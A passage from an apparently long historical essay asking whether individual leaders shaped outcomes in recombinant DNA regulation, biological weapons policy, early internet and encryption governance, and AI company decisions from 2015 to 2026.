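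Wright objected that the published summary of the Falmouth meeting stressed the agreement about epidemics and played down concerns that K-12 might pass its genes to hardier bacteria. This is a serious complaint about how officials used the evidence. But both the evidence and financial interests favoured relaxing the rules, and either might have been enough to bring that about, perhaps a year or two later than it happened.

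*Taking responsibility* (Hurlbut, 2025) argues that Asilomar's legacy is its approach to scientific self-regulation rather than its particular rules. On that view, Asilomar passes the persistence test even though the rules soon weakened. At the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 meeting, the historian Luis Campos called it an "extraordinary and improbable assembly," according to Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*. If he is right, a few concerned scientists would probably not be enough to repeat it in another field.

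### Similar rules in Britain

In Britain, the Medical Research Council stopped the experiments listed in the Berg letter, and a working party under Lord Ashby weighed the benefits and hazards. A second working party then proposed a permanent advisory group.

| | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| First response | Scientists pause voluntarily | The Medical Research Council stops the same experiments |
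| Permanent body | Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, at first almost all scientists | Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group, with trade unionists and public representatives as well as scientists |
| Who has to comply | Scientists with NIH money, and later other federal money | From 1978, everyone has to notify the authorities of such work, including companies |
| Main relaxation | From the end of 1978 | From 1979 |

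Officials in the two countries did not work independently, so their similar rules, unlike independent inventions, are not good evidence that conditions dictated the result. The Ashby working party existed because of the Berg letter, and Fredrickson lists Brenner as a member of both the working party and the Asilomar organising committee. In *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, Cassata and de Chadarevian (2025) show that the European Molecular Biology Organization helped to shape guidelines on both sides of the Atlantic. The shared approach to containment is therefore mostly evidence of imitation, or of the same people giving the same advice in both countries.

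The differences between Britain and America are better evidence that existing laws and events shaped regulation. Britain already had a general law on safety at work, passed in 1974, which officials could extend to laboratories and companies. It was also worried by a recent accident in which smallpox escaped from a London laboratory in March 1973 and two people died. American officials had no law that clearly covered all the research, so they relied on the NIH's power to withdraw funding. It is hard to see how a different chairman in either country would have changed these circumstances.

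### Cambridge and Congress

Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory, the second-highest containment level, in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Some of its own biologists objected, and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, held a public hearing on 23 June 1976, the day the NIH released its guidelines. Leading biologists wrote to defend the research, including Lederberg (1976) in *The Nobel Letters*. Vellucci wanted to halt the research for two years, but in July the city council chose a three-month moratorium on the riskier experiments, which it later extended. That month it also appointed a review board of residents, whose members included an engineer, a doctor, a nun and Krimsky.

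The board recommended allowing the work under the NIH guidelines with a few extra precautions, and the council agreed in February 1977. Vellucci had quarrelled with Harvard for years and enjoyed the fight, so another mayor might have held a quieter hearing. But the other councillors refused to pass the long ban he wanted, and the board of residents reached much the same conclusion as the NIH. His lasting effect was to give the city a say in regulating the research, since it kept its own rules for recombinant DNA.

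Members of Congress introduced several bills in 1977 to extend the rules to companies. Senator Edward Kennedy wanted an independent commission to regulate the research, while Representative Paul Rogers proposed a less drastic scheme. *Science Policy Implications of DNA Recombinant Molecule Research* (1977), the record of the House hearings, includes the argument that the public ran most of the risk and so had to make the decision. Berg was having doubts about what he had started. "In that time and place it was the right thing to do," he told a television interviewer that March, as quoted in *Distillations*, a magazine on the history of science. He added that he didn't know what he would answer if he had to do it over again.

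Fredrickson, who directed the NIH from 1975 to 1981, contributed to both sides of the fight over the bills. He chaired a committee of federal agencies that recommended legislation in March 1977, because nobody could otherwise bind private companies. He preferred one national standard to many local ones. As scientists lobbied against Kennedy's bill and reassuring evidence arrived, he kept revising the NIH guidelines and encouraged companies to follow them voluntarily. Kennedy stopped supporting his own bill in September, and no bill became law.

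Fredrickson's working system made it easier for Congress not to pass a law. He also held public hearings and published the reasons for his decisions. A more secretive director might have done neither and lost some trust. But any likely head of the NIH would have wanted to keep control within the agency, and the scientists would have lobbied anyway. A different director would probably have affected the quality of the rules more than whether the bills passed.

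### The insulin race

The rules had a lasting effect that nobody at Asilomar had planned. Diabetics in the 1970s injected insulin from pigs and cattle, and several groups wanted to make human insulin in bacteria. Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard planned to copy the natural gene from human tissue. The NIH treated such DNA as especially risky, partly because it might contain unnoticed viruses, and required a P4 laboratory, which Harvard did not have.

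In September 1978 Gilbert's team flew to Porton Down, a British government laboratory that had once worked on biological weapons, to do the experiment under maximum containment. Rat DNA had contaminated their material, so they ended up with the gene for rat insulin. In early 1977 a rival group at the University of California, San Francisco, had used a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified, and had to destroy its clones and start again.

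Genentech used artificial genes instead of the natural one. Human insulin has two chains, of 21 and 30 amino acids, and three letters of DNA specify each amino acid, so the two genes needed only 153 letters in total, plus a few to mark where each began and ended. Chemists at the City of Hope hospital near Los Angeles built them from simple chemicals. DNA made this way could not contain a stray virus, so the company could work with less containment. As a private firm, it also had no legal duty to follow the guidelines, although it said it followed them. It announced on 6 September 1978 that its bacteria had made human insulin.

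Genentech might have won anyway, because its method suited a small protein. But without the P4 requirement, Gilbert's group could have started on human DNA earlier and repeated a failed experiment at home within days. The rules may have helped determine which company became the industry's first great success. They probably made little difference to patients, since it took until October 1982 to scale up production, complete the trials and win American approval.

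### Biological weapons

In his opening remarks at Asilomar, Baltimore ruled out any discussion of biological weapons, although he thought recombinant DNA might be the most potent technology for making them. One working group wanted the meeting to call for an international ban on altering microbes for military purposes. Berg and Baltimore kept this call out of the final statement. Berg instead offered a sentence saying that scientists should not do certain experiments with the containment then available.

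President Richard Nixon had announced in November 1969 that the United States would give up biological weapons and destroy its stocks. Cobb credits Matthew Meselson, a Harvard molecular biologist who had campaigned against the weapons, with a significant role through his friendship with Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser. But Nixon's defence secretary and science advisers also favoured giving them up. The United States had nuclear weapons and little military use for biological ones, which a poorer country could copy cheaply. Meselson probably made the decision somewhat more likely and more complete, but saying that it depended on him would overstate his role.

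States signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development and possession of biological weapons, in 1972, and it came into force in March 1975, a month after the Asilomar conference. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) points out that individual scientists organised the conference while states organised the treaty. The treaty had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union was already breaking it despite having signed it.

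By the usual account, the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov persuaded Leonid Brezhnev's government in the early 1970s that genetic engineering could produce new weapons and that Soviet biology was dangerously behind. In response, the government started a secret programme, codenamed Ferment, that eventually employed many thousands of people. Ovchinnikov also wanted money for molecular biology, which had suffered badly under Stalin, and the army was the most reliable source of funding.

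By the replacement test, Ovchinnikov mattered more than Meselson, though the difference is smaller than the story suggests. Few Soviet biologists had his access to the leadership. But the army had worked on biological weapons for decades, and some participants credit the virologist Viktor Zhdanov with making a similar case. Without Ovchinnikov, the Soviet Union would probably still have had biological weapons, but with a later and smaller effort to improve them by genetic engineering.

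The United States gave up biological weapons, and a few years later the Soviet Union expanded its work on them. This contrast fits poorly with a simple theory of competition. Allan Dafoe's mechanism can accommodate the American decision, because it requires a real advantage and American leaders thought biological weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal. It does not explain why Soviet leaders, who also had a nuclear arsenal, reached the opposite conclusion. Part of the answer is that they suspected the American renunciation was a trick, and the advice of an ambitious scientist may well be another part.

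Cobb suggests that Meselson, who did not attend Asilomar, would have helped the participants understand the weapons threat. He might have, but by the action test he would probably have changed little in Moscow. An American arms-control official told Baltimore soon after the conference that the treaty already covered new kinds of biological weapon. Two of the five Soviet scientists at Asilomar came from the institute that Ovchinnikov directed, but this does not show that they knew of the programme. The programme outlived Ovchinnikov, who died in 1988, and Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it only in 1992.

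## The early internet and its rules, 1983–2000

A computer network is useful only if its machines follow the same rules, whereas a biologist can use a new technique even if no one else does. Early choices about network rules should therefore pass the persistence test more easily. Once many people follow a rule, anyone who abandons it alone loses contact with the rest, so an early choice can outlast the person who made it and the reasons for it.

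Protocols are the rules computers follow to exchange data. ARPANET's original protocol, NCP, worked only within a single network. TCP/IP has two main parts. IP gives every machine a numerical address and passes packets of data from one network to the next. TCP puts the packets in order and has the sender resend any that are missing. The domain name system translates names such as example.org, which are easier to remember than numbers, into addresses.

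### A deadline for ARPANET

The Defense Department gave ARPANET's users more than a year's notice of the switch to TCP/IP. Under the *NCP/TCP transition plan* (Postel, 1981), every organisation with a computer on the network was to start work by January 1982 and finish within the year. On 1 January 1983 ARPA, the department's research agency, stopped supporting the old protocol, NCP, and anyone who wanted to stay connected had to switch. Some sites were late. *NCP to TCP/IP Transition* (Bärwolff, 2009), a query to a mailing list on internet history, cites progress reports suggesting that the work went on until mid-1983.

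The deadline for switching from NCP to TCP/IP passes the action test, because it gave TCP/IP a working network and experienced users while its main rival existed mostly on paper. It does badly on the replacement test. ARPA wanted to join its wired network to radio and satellite networks. NCP could not do this, so anyone running the programme would have had to replace it. Vint Cerf, one of TCP/IP's two designers, left ARPA for the telephone company MCI in 1982, and the switch still went ahead.

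Cerf and Robert Kahn also owed more to other designers than their fame suggests. The historian Andrew Russell describes in *OSI* (IEEE Spectrum, 2013) how they drew on the work of Louis Pouzin, a French engineer whose network, Cyclades, sent each packet separately without first setting up a connection. In 1975 an international committee of telephone engineers rejected a protocol of this kind as too risky. Cerf gave up on the committees and joined Kahn at ARPA, which could pay its contractors to use the design. The French government withdrew Pouzin's funding over the next three years. Pouzin is about the best example history offers of someone who could have replaced Cerf and Kahn, but he lacked a patient funder.

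### Jennings and the science network

In 1985 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) hired the Irish network manager Dennis Jennings to connect its new supercomputer centres. Congress had approved about half a billion dollars for supercomputing over five years and set aside a tenth of it for a network. In his lecture slides, *A Personal History of the Early Internet* (2025), Jennings lists his decisions and the alternatives he had.

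Jennings planned a general network, NSFNET, for all academic researchers. A national backbone would join regional networks, which would connect whole campuses, and everyone who took NSFNET money had to use TCP/IP. He could instead have given each centre money to build a network for its own users. The San Diego centre already had one that used a protocol called MFEnet, and the centre at Princeton planned to use DECnet, which belonged to the computer maker Digital.

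Most governments preferred Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a set of protocols that international committees were still writing, to TCP/IP. In February 1985 the National Research Council advised the Defense Department to move eventually to OSI alone. History of Computer Communications' *The Department of Defense* recounts that a senior defence official accepted this advice but noted that nobody yet sold OSI products. In 1988 the Commerce Department ordered federal agencies to buy computers that supported OSI from August 1990. Most European governments would not pay for internet research, according to Landweber (2015) in *Untold Internet*. Lawrence Landweber was hardly neutral, since he had led CSNET, an earlier TCP/IP network for computer scientists, but Russell's account agrees with his on the main point.

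Kesan and Shah (2001) say in *Privatizations of the Internet*, a law journal study, that the internet would "undoubtedly" have developed very differently if the NSF had made other design choices. They also say that TCP/IP was the only non-proprietary protocol available in 1985, which suggests that another director would have chosen it too. The NSF had already funded CSNET, and Jennings mentions TCP/IP alongside a 1984 networking report that he contributed to before the NSF hired him.

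A different director would more probably have made a different choice about whether to make the protocol compulsory. Jennings says that letting each centre choose its own protocol might have worked well in the short term, and the centres' directors at first rejected his plan for a shared backbone. An official who wanted to avoid conflict could have connected only the supercomputer users.

The number of computers on the TCP/IP internet is a rough measure of the growth that followed. According to History of Computer Communications, there were 235 in May 1982, 1,961 in October 1985 and 56,000 in October 1988. The number doubled about every 13 months in the first period and about every seven months in the second. NSFNET doesn't fully explain the faster growth. Universities were also buying workstations and wiring their campuses, Berkeley's version of the Unix operating system included TCP/IP,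 and the consultant Dan Lynch was persuading manufacturers to support it. Representatives of 65 manufacturers came to his first workshop in August 1986.

OSI would have struggled even without Jennings. Its committees could not choose between the telephone engineers' approach and Pouzin's, so they included both. Companies had to buy the standards on paper, while TCP/IP software was often free. In 1989 Brian Carpenter, who supported OSI, gave a talk called "Is OSI Too Late?" and got a standing ovation. In *OSI*, a comment on Russell's article, Chiappa (2013), an engineer who worked on the internet protocols, gives more weight to the fact that TCP/IP already had more users, since a newcomer gains most by joining the larger network. Abbate, in *Government, Business, and the Making of the Internet*, notes that no computer maker or telephone company dominated networking with its own technology.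 So TCP/IP would probably have won anyway, but perhaps some years later and after American scientists had used several incompatible networks for a time.

### Handing the network to companies

Stephen Wolff took over the NSF's networking programme in 1986. *Internet Ascendant, Part 2* (2020), a chapter of an online history of technology, says that he was largely responsible for the decisions that made the internet private. NSFNET's rules allowed only traffic that supported research and scholarship, but Wolff interpreted them broadly. In 1988, at Cerf's urging, the government let MCI's commercial email service connect, on the grounds that researchers could then write to more people. Wolff also encouraged the regional networks to sell connections to businesses.

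Wolff had almost no personal effect on whether the network went private. *Commercialization of the Internet* (Kahin, 1990) quotes a federal plan of May 1989 that already expected industry to "supplant the government in supplying these network services". Both political parties favoured private ownership, as did the telephone companies, which had laid far more optical fibre than they could use. The NSF paid less than $3 million of the backbone's annual cost of about $10 million, and IBM, MCI and the state of Michigan covered the rest. The closest thing to opposition that Kesan and Shah found was Senator Daniel Inouye's proposal to reserve part of the network's capacity for non-commercial users, which almost everyone rejected.

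Wolff had more influence over the terms of commercial access. In 1990 the backbone's operators set up a company, Advanced Network & Services (ANS), to run it, and on 10 September Wolff wrote that ANS could connect commercial customers. Neither he nor the company announced this. Rival providers learned of it about a year later, when one of them asked for the documents. The NSF's inspector general found almost no record of the reasons for the decision and no sign of a review. Wolff reasonably feared that the companies would build a separate commercial internet if he refused, but that does not explain the secrecy. A more cautious official might well have asked for comments first.

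The quarrel that followed hastened the end of the public network. In 1991, three of ANS's rivals set up their own exchange so that they could swap traffic without paying ANS. The NSF then planned a system in which several private backbones would meet at four exchange points, and it shut down its own backbone on 30 April 1995. It did not require the large backbone companies to accept traffic from smaller ones on equal terms. Kesan and Shah argue that this let the largest companies keep newcomers out, and they blame the government for treating privatisation as an end in itself. In *Privatizing the Internet*, Abbate (2010) describes a process full of competing plans and unexpected events. Even so, the outcome may never have been much in doubt, because the plans differed mainly over how to privatise the network.

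### Gopher and the World Wide Web

By 1993 two publicly funded institutions had each developed a way to find documents on the internet, and that year they made opposite decisions about charging for their software. Gopher, from the University of Minnesota, showed menus of folders and files. The Web, from CERN, let readers follow links from one document to another. Early in the year Minnesota announced fees for some users of its Gopher server software, mainly commercial ones. On 30 April CERN put its Web software into the public domain.

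Gopher was well ahead of the Web at the time. *Gopher Protocol*, a page on Minnesota's computing history, puts Gopher's peak at 6,958 servers. According to CERN, the Web had just over 500 known servers and accounted for 1% of internet traffic by late 1993. Fortune (2016) reports that the Web carried more traffic than Gopher by the spring of 1994.

Some people predicted this within days of the fee announcement. In a message titled *FYI*, Franks (1993), a mathematician at Northwestern University, complained that scholarly journals could not afford $5,000 a year plus 7.5% of their gross receipts, and saw a golden opportunity for the Web. Tim Berners-Lee also blamed the fee in his book *Weaving the Web*, as quoted by the online dictionary VDict.

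Mark McCahill, who led the Gopher team, disagreed. In *An Interview with Mark P. McCahill* (McCahill and Frana, 2001), he mostly blames Mosaic, a Web browser that the University of Illinois released in 1993. Mosaic showed pictures inside the text and could also open Gopher menus, though badly. People therefore stopped using Minnesota's own program, and the team could no longer improve what users saw. McCahill had also designed Gopher for slow telephone connections and cheap computers, which mattered less as both got faster. His team of five or six had no time to write a competing browser, and he spent much of the next year and a half giving talks. McCahill had an obvious interest in this explanation, as Berners-Lee had in the other.

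Comparing Gopher with the Web cannot settle which of the four proposed causes (the fee, the pictures, the links and the faster machines) led to Gopher's decline, because by Fearon's count two cases and four causes leave minus three degrees of freedom. The dates don't help much to separate the causes either, since the fee announcement, CERN's release and the first full version of Mosaic came within about three months. The fee applied only to the University of Minnesota's own software, as McCahill wrote in an online post at the time, and anyone could write another Gopher server for free. The fee probably did its damage by making people distrust the university, and it sped up a decline that better browsers would have caused anyway.

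The comparison is a little more informative about CERN. If a fee could drive users away from Gopher, which had thousands of servers, it could have done much more damage to the Web, which had a few dozen. CERN's decision therefore passes the action test better than Minnesota's does. Two directors, Walter Hoogland and Helmut Weber, signed the release (Dinmore, 2023, *30 years of a free and open Web*), which Berners-Lee had pressed for. Other directors would probably have agreed. CERN Courier (2019) traces the decision to the laboratory's founding, and CERN's convention obliges it to make its results generally available. CERN was a physics laboratory with no plans to sell software, while McCahill's department faced budget cuts and possible layoffs, so if McCahill and Berners-Lee had swapped employers, Gopher might have been the free system.

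*World-Wide Web Software Put Into Public Domain* (Berners-Lee, 1993) made clear that CERN's release of the web software set no precedent for its other software. CERN's directors could easily have delayed the release or kept some rights, without anyone outside noticing what had been lost. This was one of the few choices about the early internet that nobody could reverse, because software in the public domain stays there.

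### Postel and the root servers

For most of the internet's first two decades, Jon Postel kept its lists of names and numbers at the University of Southern California, under contracts with the Defense Department. The most important list was the root, a short file that tells computers where to look up names with endings such as .com, .org and .uk. Thirteen root servers held copies, and twelve of them took theirs from a machine at Network Solutions, a company that had registered names for the NSF since 1993 and charged for them since 1995.

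Postel and several internet organisations wanted to add new endings and give Network Solutions some competition, but the US government had not accepted their plan. On 28 January 1998 he emailed operators of the root servers and asked them to copy the file from his machine instead. Eight of the twelve switched. The other four belonged to Network Solutions, NASA and the armed forces. Ordinary users noticed nothing because the two files were identical. But Postel could now have added a new ending on the eight servers that had switched by editing his own file.

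Ira Magaziner, President Clinton's adviser on internet policy, heard about the change while at a conference in Switzerland. He telephoned Postel and the university and told Postel to reverse it. Postel said it had been a test, and within about a week the servers were following Network Solutions again.

Hardly anyone else could have done this. The operators did not work for Postel and had no duty to obey him, but they had trusted him for years. His request therefore passes the replacement test more clearly than almost any decision in this history, though it clearly fails the persistence test. Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu, in *Who Controls the Internet?*, take the episode as evidence that governments' power to punish lay behind the engineers' authority all along. That is mostly right, but the government also needed the engineers, because it had no staff who could have run the root servers if the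 operators had refused to cooperate.

Postel's authority depended on consent, so it was strong while the only people who mattered were engineers who agreed with him. By 1998, trademark owners, Network Solutions and foreign governments all had something to lose from a change to the root. None of them had reason to defer to Postel, and he had no court or contract to enforce his decisions.

Two days after his email, the Commerce Department published a proposal that officials had been preparing for months, to move management of the names and numbers to a private non-profit body. That body, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), was founded that September. Postel helped to design it and was going to be its chief technical officer, but he died on 16 October, aged 55. The government still signed its agreement with ICANN in November. Milton Mueller's *Ruling the Root* explains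 ICANN's early rules mainly by bargaining among trademark owners, established technical bodies and governments. These groups would have wanted much the same rules if Postel had never sent his email. The United States kept the final say over changes to the root until 2016.

### Encryption

After two groups had invented public-key cryptography, the US government had to decide whether to let people publish it, use it and sell it abroad. In 1977 an employee of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, wrote to an engineers' association to warn that publishing papers on the subject might break arms export law. He seems to have acted on his own initiative, but the letter alarmed researchers.

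Admiral Bobby Inman, who became the NSA's director that year, wanted some control over publication. He went to see academics, including Martin Hellman, and eventually settled for a voluntary arrangement. In 1981 a panel of academics and NSA representatives recommended that authors send their papers to the agency before publication. The NSA could ask for changes, which the authors could refuse to make.

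This bargain resembled the censorship of fission research that Gregory Breit arranged in 1940, but in peacetime it held back very little. Inman's manner probably spared both sides some lawsuits. A harsher director would have had trouble going much further, because government lawyers had advised in 1978 that using export law to stop publication was probably unconstitutional. The bargain was also voluntary. In 1989, after the NSA objected to a paper by Ralph Merkle, then at Xerox, the programmer John Gilmore got a copy and posted it online.

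Two years later Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released PGP, a free program that let anyone with a personal computer encrypt email. He rushed the release because a Senate bill included a clause urging companies to make sure the government could read their customers' messages. Copies soon spread abroad. Federal investigators spent about three years considering whether he had illegally exported a weapon, then dropped the case in January 1996.

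Zimmermann took a personal risk by releasing PGP, but its encryption method had been public since 1977, and another American programmer released a similar free program within about a year. PGP was easier to get and better known, so it probably brought private email encryption to activists and hobbyists somewhat sooner, though most other people didn't use it.

The Clinton administration tried a different approach in April 1993 with the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls strongly while still letting the police decrypt them. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's secret key. At the start of a call, the chip sent a 128-bit field that identified it and contained that call's key in encrypted form. With a warrant, the police could get both halves of the chip's key and use them to decrypt the call. The receiving chip checked the field and would not work if it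 was wrong.

In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that the check was only 16 bits long, so a random field had a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing. A user could generate random fields and test them on his own chip until one passed, which took Blaze's equipment about 42 minutes on average. The recipient's chip would accept the false field, and the police would find nothing useful in it. The delay made the trick impractical for most telephone calls but not for stored files or email.

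Clipper was already failing when Blaze embarrassed the government. Civil liberties groups and most of the computer industry opposed it, foreigners had no reason to buy a telephone whose calls American agents could decrypt, and the scheme was voluntary. The NSA had developed the technology under the previous president, so Clinton's choice to promote it also does poorly on the replacement test.

Export limits lasted longer because the government could enforce them against companies. For years American firms could generally export mass-market encryption only with 40-bit keys. In 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, broke a message encrypted by the export version of the Netscape browser, using about 120 borrowed computers for eight days. Buyers could see that the American product was weak, and foreign companies were free to sell stronger encryption. By 1999 a majority of the House of Representatives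 had sponsored a bill to relax the rules, and a federal appeals court had ruled that they violated free speech. The administration ended most of the limits in January 2000. Another president might have kept them for another year or two, but is very unlikely to have kept them for another ten.

### Liability for other people's words

In May 1995 an American court ruled that the online service Prodigy was as responsible for a user's post as a newspaper would be for a letter it printed. The anonymous user had accused the brokerage Stratton Oakmont of fraud, and the firm had sued Prodigy. The judge reasoned that Prodigy acted as an editor because it removed offensive messages. Another service, CompuServe, had won a similar case in 1991, partly because it did not review what it carried. A company could therefore protect itself by not moderating at all.

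Representatives Chris Cox, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, drafted an answer that summer, which became Section 230 of the Communications Act in February 1996. Its main sentence says that no online service "shall be treated as the publisher or speaker" of what someone else has posted. Another part protects services that remove material in good faith.

The House approved Cox and Wyden's proposal by 420 votes to 4, which suggests that Congress would have overturned the Prodigy ruling without either man, but it might have passed a different rule. Under the copyright law Congress passed in 1998, a service that hosts a pirated film is protected only if it takes the film down when the owner complains. The European Union adopted a broader rule in 2000, under which a host can lose its protection if it knows about illegal content and leaves it up. Cox and Wyden included no such condition.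 A federal appeals court ruled in a 1997 case against America Online that a service was protected even after a victim had complained, and other courts followed.

Europe makes a better comparison than Gopher, because people there used the same technology and often the same websites. The European rule did not stop social networks or online shops from operating. So Section 230 probably did less to create such companies than its admirers say, but it changed what an American could do about a false and damaging post. Cox and Wyden share the credit or blame with the judges, who could have read the law more narrowly. Congress made an exception for sex trafficking in 2018 and left the main protection in place.

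### Which choices fixed the rules

Cox and Wyden's broad immunity is the strongest example of a personal choice that set a lasting rule, because other legislators facing the same problem wrote something different. Jennings's insistence on a single protocol ranks second, although it mostly affected how soon and how widely American universities adopted a standard that was likely to win anyway. CERN's release had equally lasting effects but depended less on one person. Wolff's failure to secure an interconnection rule also had lasting effects, but few officials would have fought for one in the early 1990s, when Washington was deregulating. The 1983 switch, the sale of internet access, the founding of ICANN and the end of export limits would probably have happened within a few years even with other people in the same posts.

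Timing and difficulty of enforcement distinguish these cases better than the fame or determination of the people involved. Jennings, Cox and Wyden acted before large companies had built a business on any alternative, and their rules gave most users and companies a reason to comply. Clipper and the export limits required the government to keep millions of people from using mathematics that was already in print. Postel did not act until the root had become valuable enough for a government to want control of it.

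## Choices made by the heads of AI companies, 2015–2026

Unlike Dennis Jennings in 1985, the heads of the frontier labs have made most of their important decisions with a great deal of money at stake. By July 2026 roughly 40% of the stock market depended on investors' hopes for AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

The heads of AI companies also face closer competition than General Groves, who had no competitor inside the United States and only distant ones abroad. OpenAI made the first famous AI chatbot, but over the next two years its lead on most new capabilities lasted no more than three months, Fortune (2024) reported. AI researchers can often join a rival in the same city, whereas Groves's scientists had nowhere else to build a bomb. *Researchers United?*, a Brookings essay by a venture capitalist, cites one technologist's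 guess that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. The essay argues that such people have more power over AI than the chief executives do.

Governments can also intervene. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that in mid-2026 American export controls forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks, and that officials made OpenAI delay the full release of one of its models.

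On the other hand, most of these executives founded their companies, so they avoided the selection process that Gautam Mukunda calls the filter, and his theory predicts that they will be unusual people. VandeHei (2026), in *How to think about the AI gods*, summarises Kevin Roose's portraits of three of them. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, considers Leo Szilard his hero and used to give every new employee *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, is a gifted salesman who believes in building ever larger models. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind and now chairs it, expected scientists and world leaders to supervise advanced AI in a laboratory until they had solved the big problems. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta told Axios that he worried more about centralised control of AI than about the other risks.

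So people with different beliefs hold similar jobs. A structuralist would expect them to act alike anyway, because investors and rivals punish anyone who doesn't. Some events since 2015 test this prediction.

### Objections to the nuclear comparison

Hatz reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to advise on AI, and recorded the main objections to doing so. A nuclear weapon is a narrow kind of device, while AI has uses across the economy. Software is harder to detect than uranium. Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology early on. AI also changes faster than institutions can respond, and governments don't agree about its dangers the way they agreed about the dangers of the bomb after Hiroshima.

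Hatz replies that most of these works don't depend on a close resemblance between AI and nuclear technology. Some borrow concepts such as deterrence, and some use a failure such as the Baruch Plan as a warning. Others point out that governments once seriously considered giving up control of a powerful technology, so similar proposals for AI aren't absurd. This is a good defence of the comparison as a source of ideas.

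The differences matter a great deal for judging individuals, though, because they affect the tests. Where private companies compete, a customer refused by one can go to another. Fast progress makes any lead harder to keep. But disagreement about the dangers leaves more room for a leader's own beliefs. Hatz also repeats the warning that nuclear history is a single case. Historians of AI have one advantage, because several executives have faced much the same choice at about the same time.

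### Founding OpenAI and Anthropic

Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI as a non-profit in December 2015. They feared that Google, which had bought DeepMind the year before, would control advanced AI alone.

Without OpenAI, researchers would still have had the transformer, the design behind modern language models, because a team at Google published it in 2017. OpenAI's contribution was to bet heavily on making such models larger. Hassabis, the most obvious alternative leader, would probably have decided differently because, according to VandeHei, he doubted that approach. But other people at Google believed in it. By 2020 they had a capable chatbot, and two of its makers left the following year, partly because Google would not release it. OpenAI therefore probably made large language models arrive a year or two earlier. It more clearly affected their form, by giving the public a general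 assistant years before Hassabis would have chosen to.

The founders' original purpose did not last. OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter that if a safety-conscious project came close to building human-level AI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) cites this promise in discussing why companies may fail to cooperate on safety even when they would all gain from it. In 2019, OpenAI set up a for-profit arm because it needed far more money than donors would give.

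Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and started Anthropic in 2021. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) gives as a reason his view that the risks of AI depend heavily on its builders' choices and that a careful company can change its rivals' behaviour. He calls this a "race to the top". For example, he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and he says those companies then nearly always take more interest in the practice.

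This is his own account of his success, but some of the record fits it. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that tied its precautions to what its models could do. OpenAI published a similar policy that December, and Google DeepMind the following May. But the resemblance is weak evidence of Anthropic's influence, because outside researchers had promoted the idea to several companies and the British government had asked for such policies before its AI safety summit. Anthropic also loosened its policy in February 2026, dropping a promise to hold back training if it could not guarantee adequate safeguards in advance.

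Amodei concedes that a leading company speeds up the whole field, though it also has more influence over its rivals. Nobody has measured which effect is larger. If Amodei's group had stayed at OpenAI, somebody else would probably have left to start a lab devoted to safety, as OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, did in 2024. But Amodei's group left three years earlier and took many of the people who had built OpenAI's best model, and a later group might not have caught up.

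### Claude before ChatGPT

By the summer of 2022 Anthropic had trained an early version of its chatbot, Claude, but decided not to release it, partly to allow more time for safety testing and partly to avoid starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, and Anthropic released Claude the following March.

Anthropic's decision not to release Claude that August delayed the public race by about three months at most, and possibly less, since few people had heard of the company. Most founders of a young company would have released the product, so the decision does fairly well on the replacement test. However, Google was also holding back a chatbot, largely to protect its reputation. The delay ended as soon as one competitor chose to release its own.

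Anthropic's silence may have hastened the release of ChatGPT. According to press reports, OpenAI's managers hurried partly because they had heard that Anthropic had its own chatbot. Georgy Flerov had similarly concluded in 1942, from the lack of American articles on fission, that the Americans were secretly working on a bomb.

ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million users within two months of its release, and Google rushed out a competitor. Altman's decision to release it clearly passes the action test for the winter of 2022, but does worse over a longer period. Meta had put a weaker chatbot online in August 2022, another start-up had opened one to the public in September, and Anthropic had a good one ready. One of them would probably have had a similar success within a year or so.

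### Five days at OpenAI

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. The directors had unusual formal power because they ran the non-profit that controlled the company, and their duty was to the non-profit's mission rather than to the company's investors.

Microsoft, the largest investor, offered to hire Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him. Within days more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, signed it too. On 21 November the company announced that Altman would return. Most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats, so the dismissal probably strengthened his position.

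This is the closest AI has come to a real replacement test, because the board tried to find a successor. It named two interim chief executives in three days. According to press reports at the time, it also approached Amodei about taking the job and merging the two companies, and he declined.

Employees may have signed because they would not work for anyone else, which would make Altman hard to replace. They may also have signed to protect their money, since they were about to sell shares at a company valuation of about $86 billion and the dismissal put the sale at risk. The same person could easily have had both motives, so the figures don't show which mattered more. It is clearer that dismissing Altman would not have slowed the research much, because most of the same people would probably have continued it at Microsoft if he had stayed out.

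The Brookings essay treats the episode as evidence that the staff hold the power. They certainly did that week, but they used it to restore a chief executive, not to change what the company built. The essay also accepts that perhaps no single employee can stop a model's release, because executives control the budgets.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In February 2026 the US Department of Defense demanded that Anthropic let it use Claude for any lawful purpose. Amodei refused to drop limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on weapons that kill without human control. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Anthropic challenged that decision in court.

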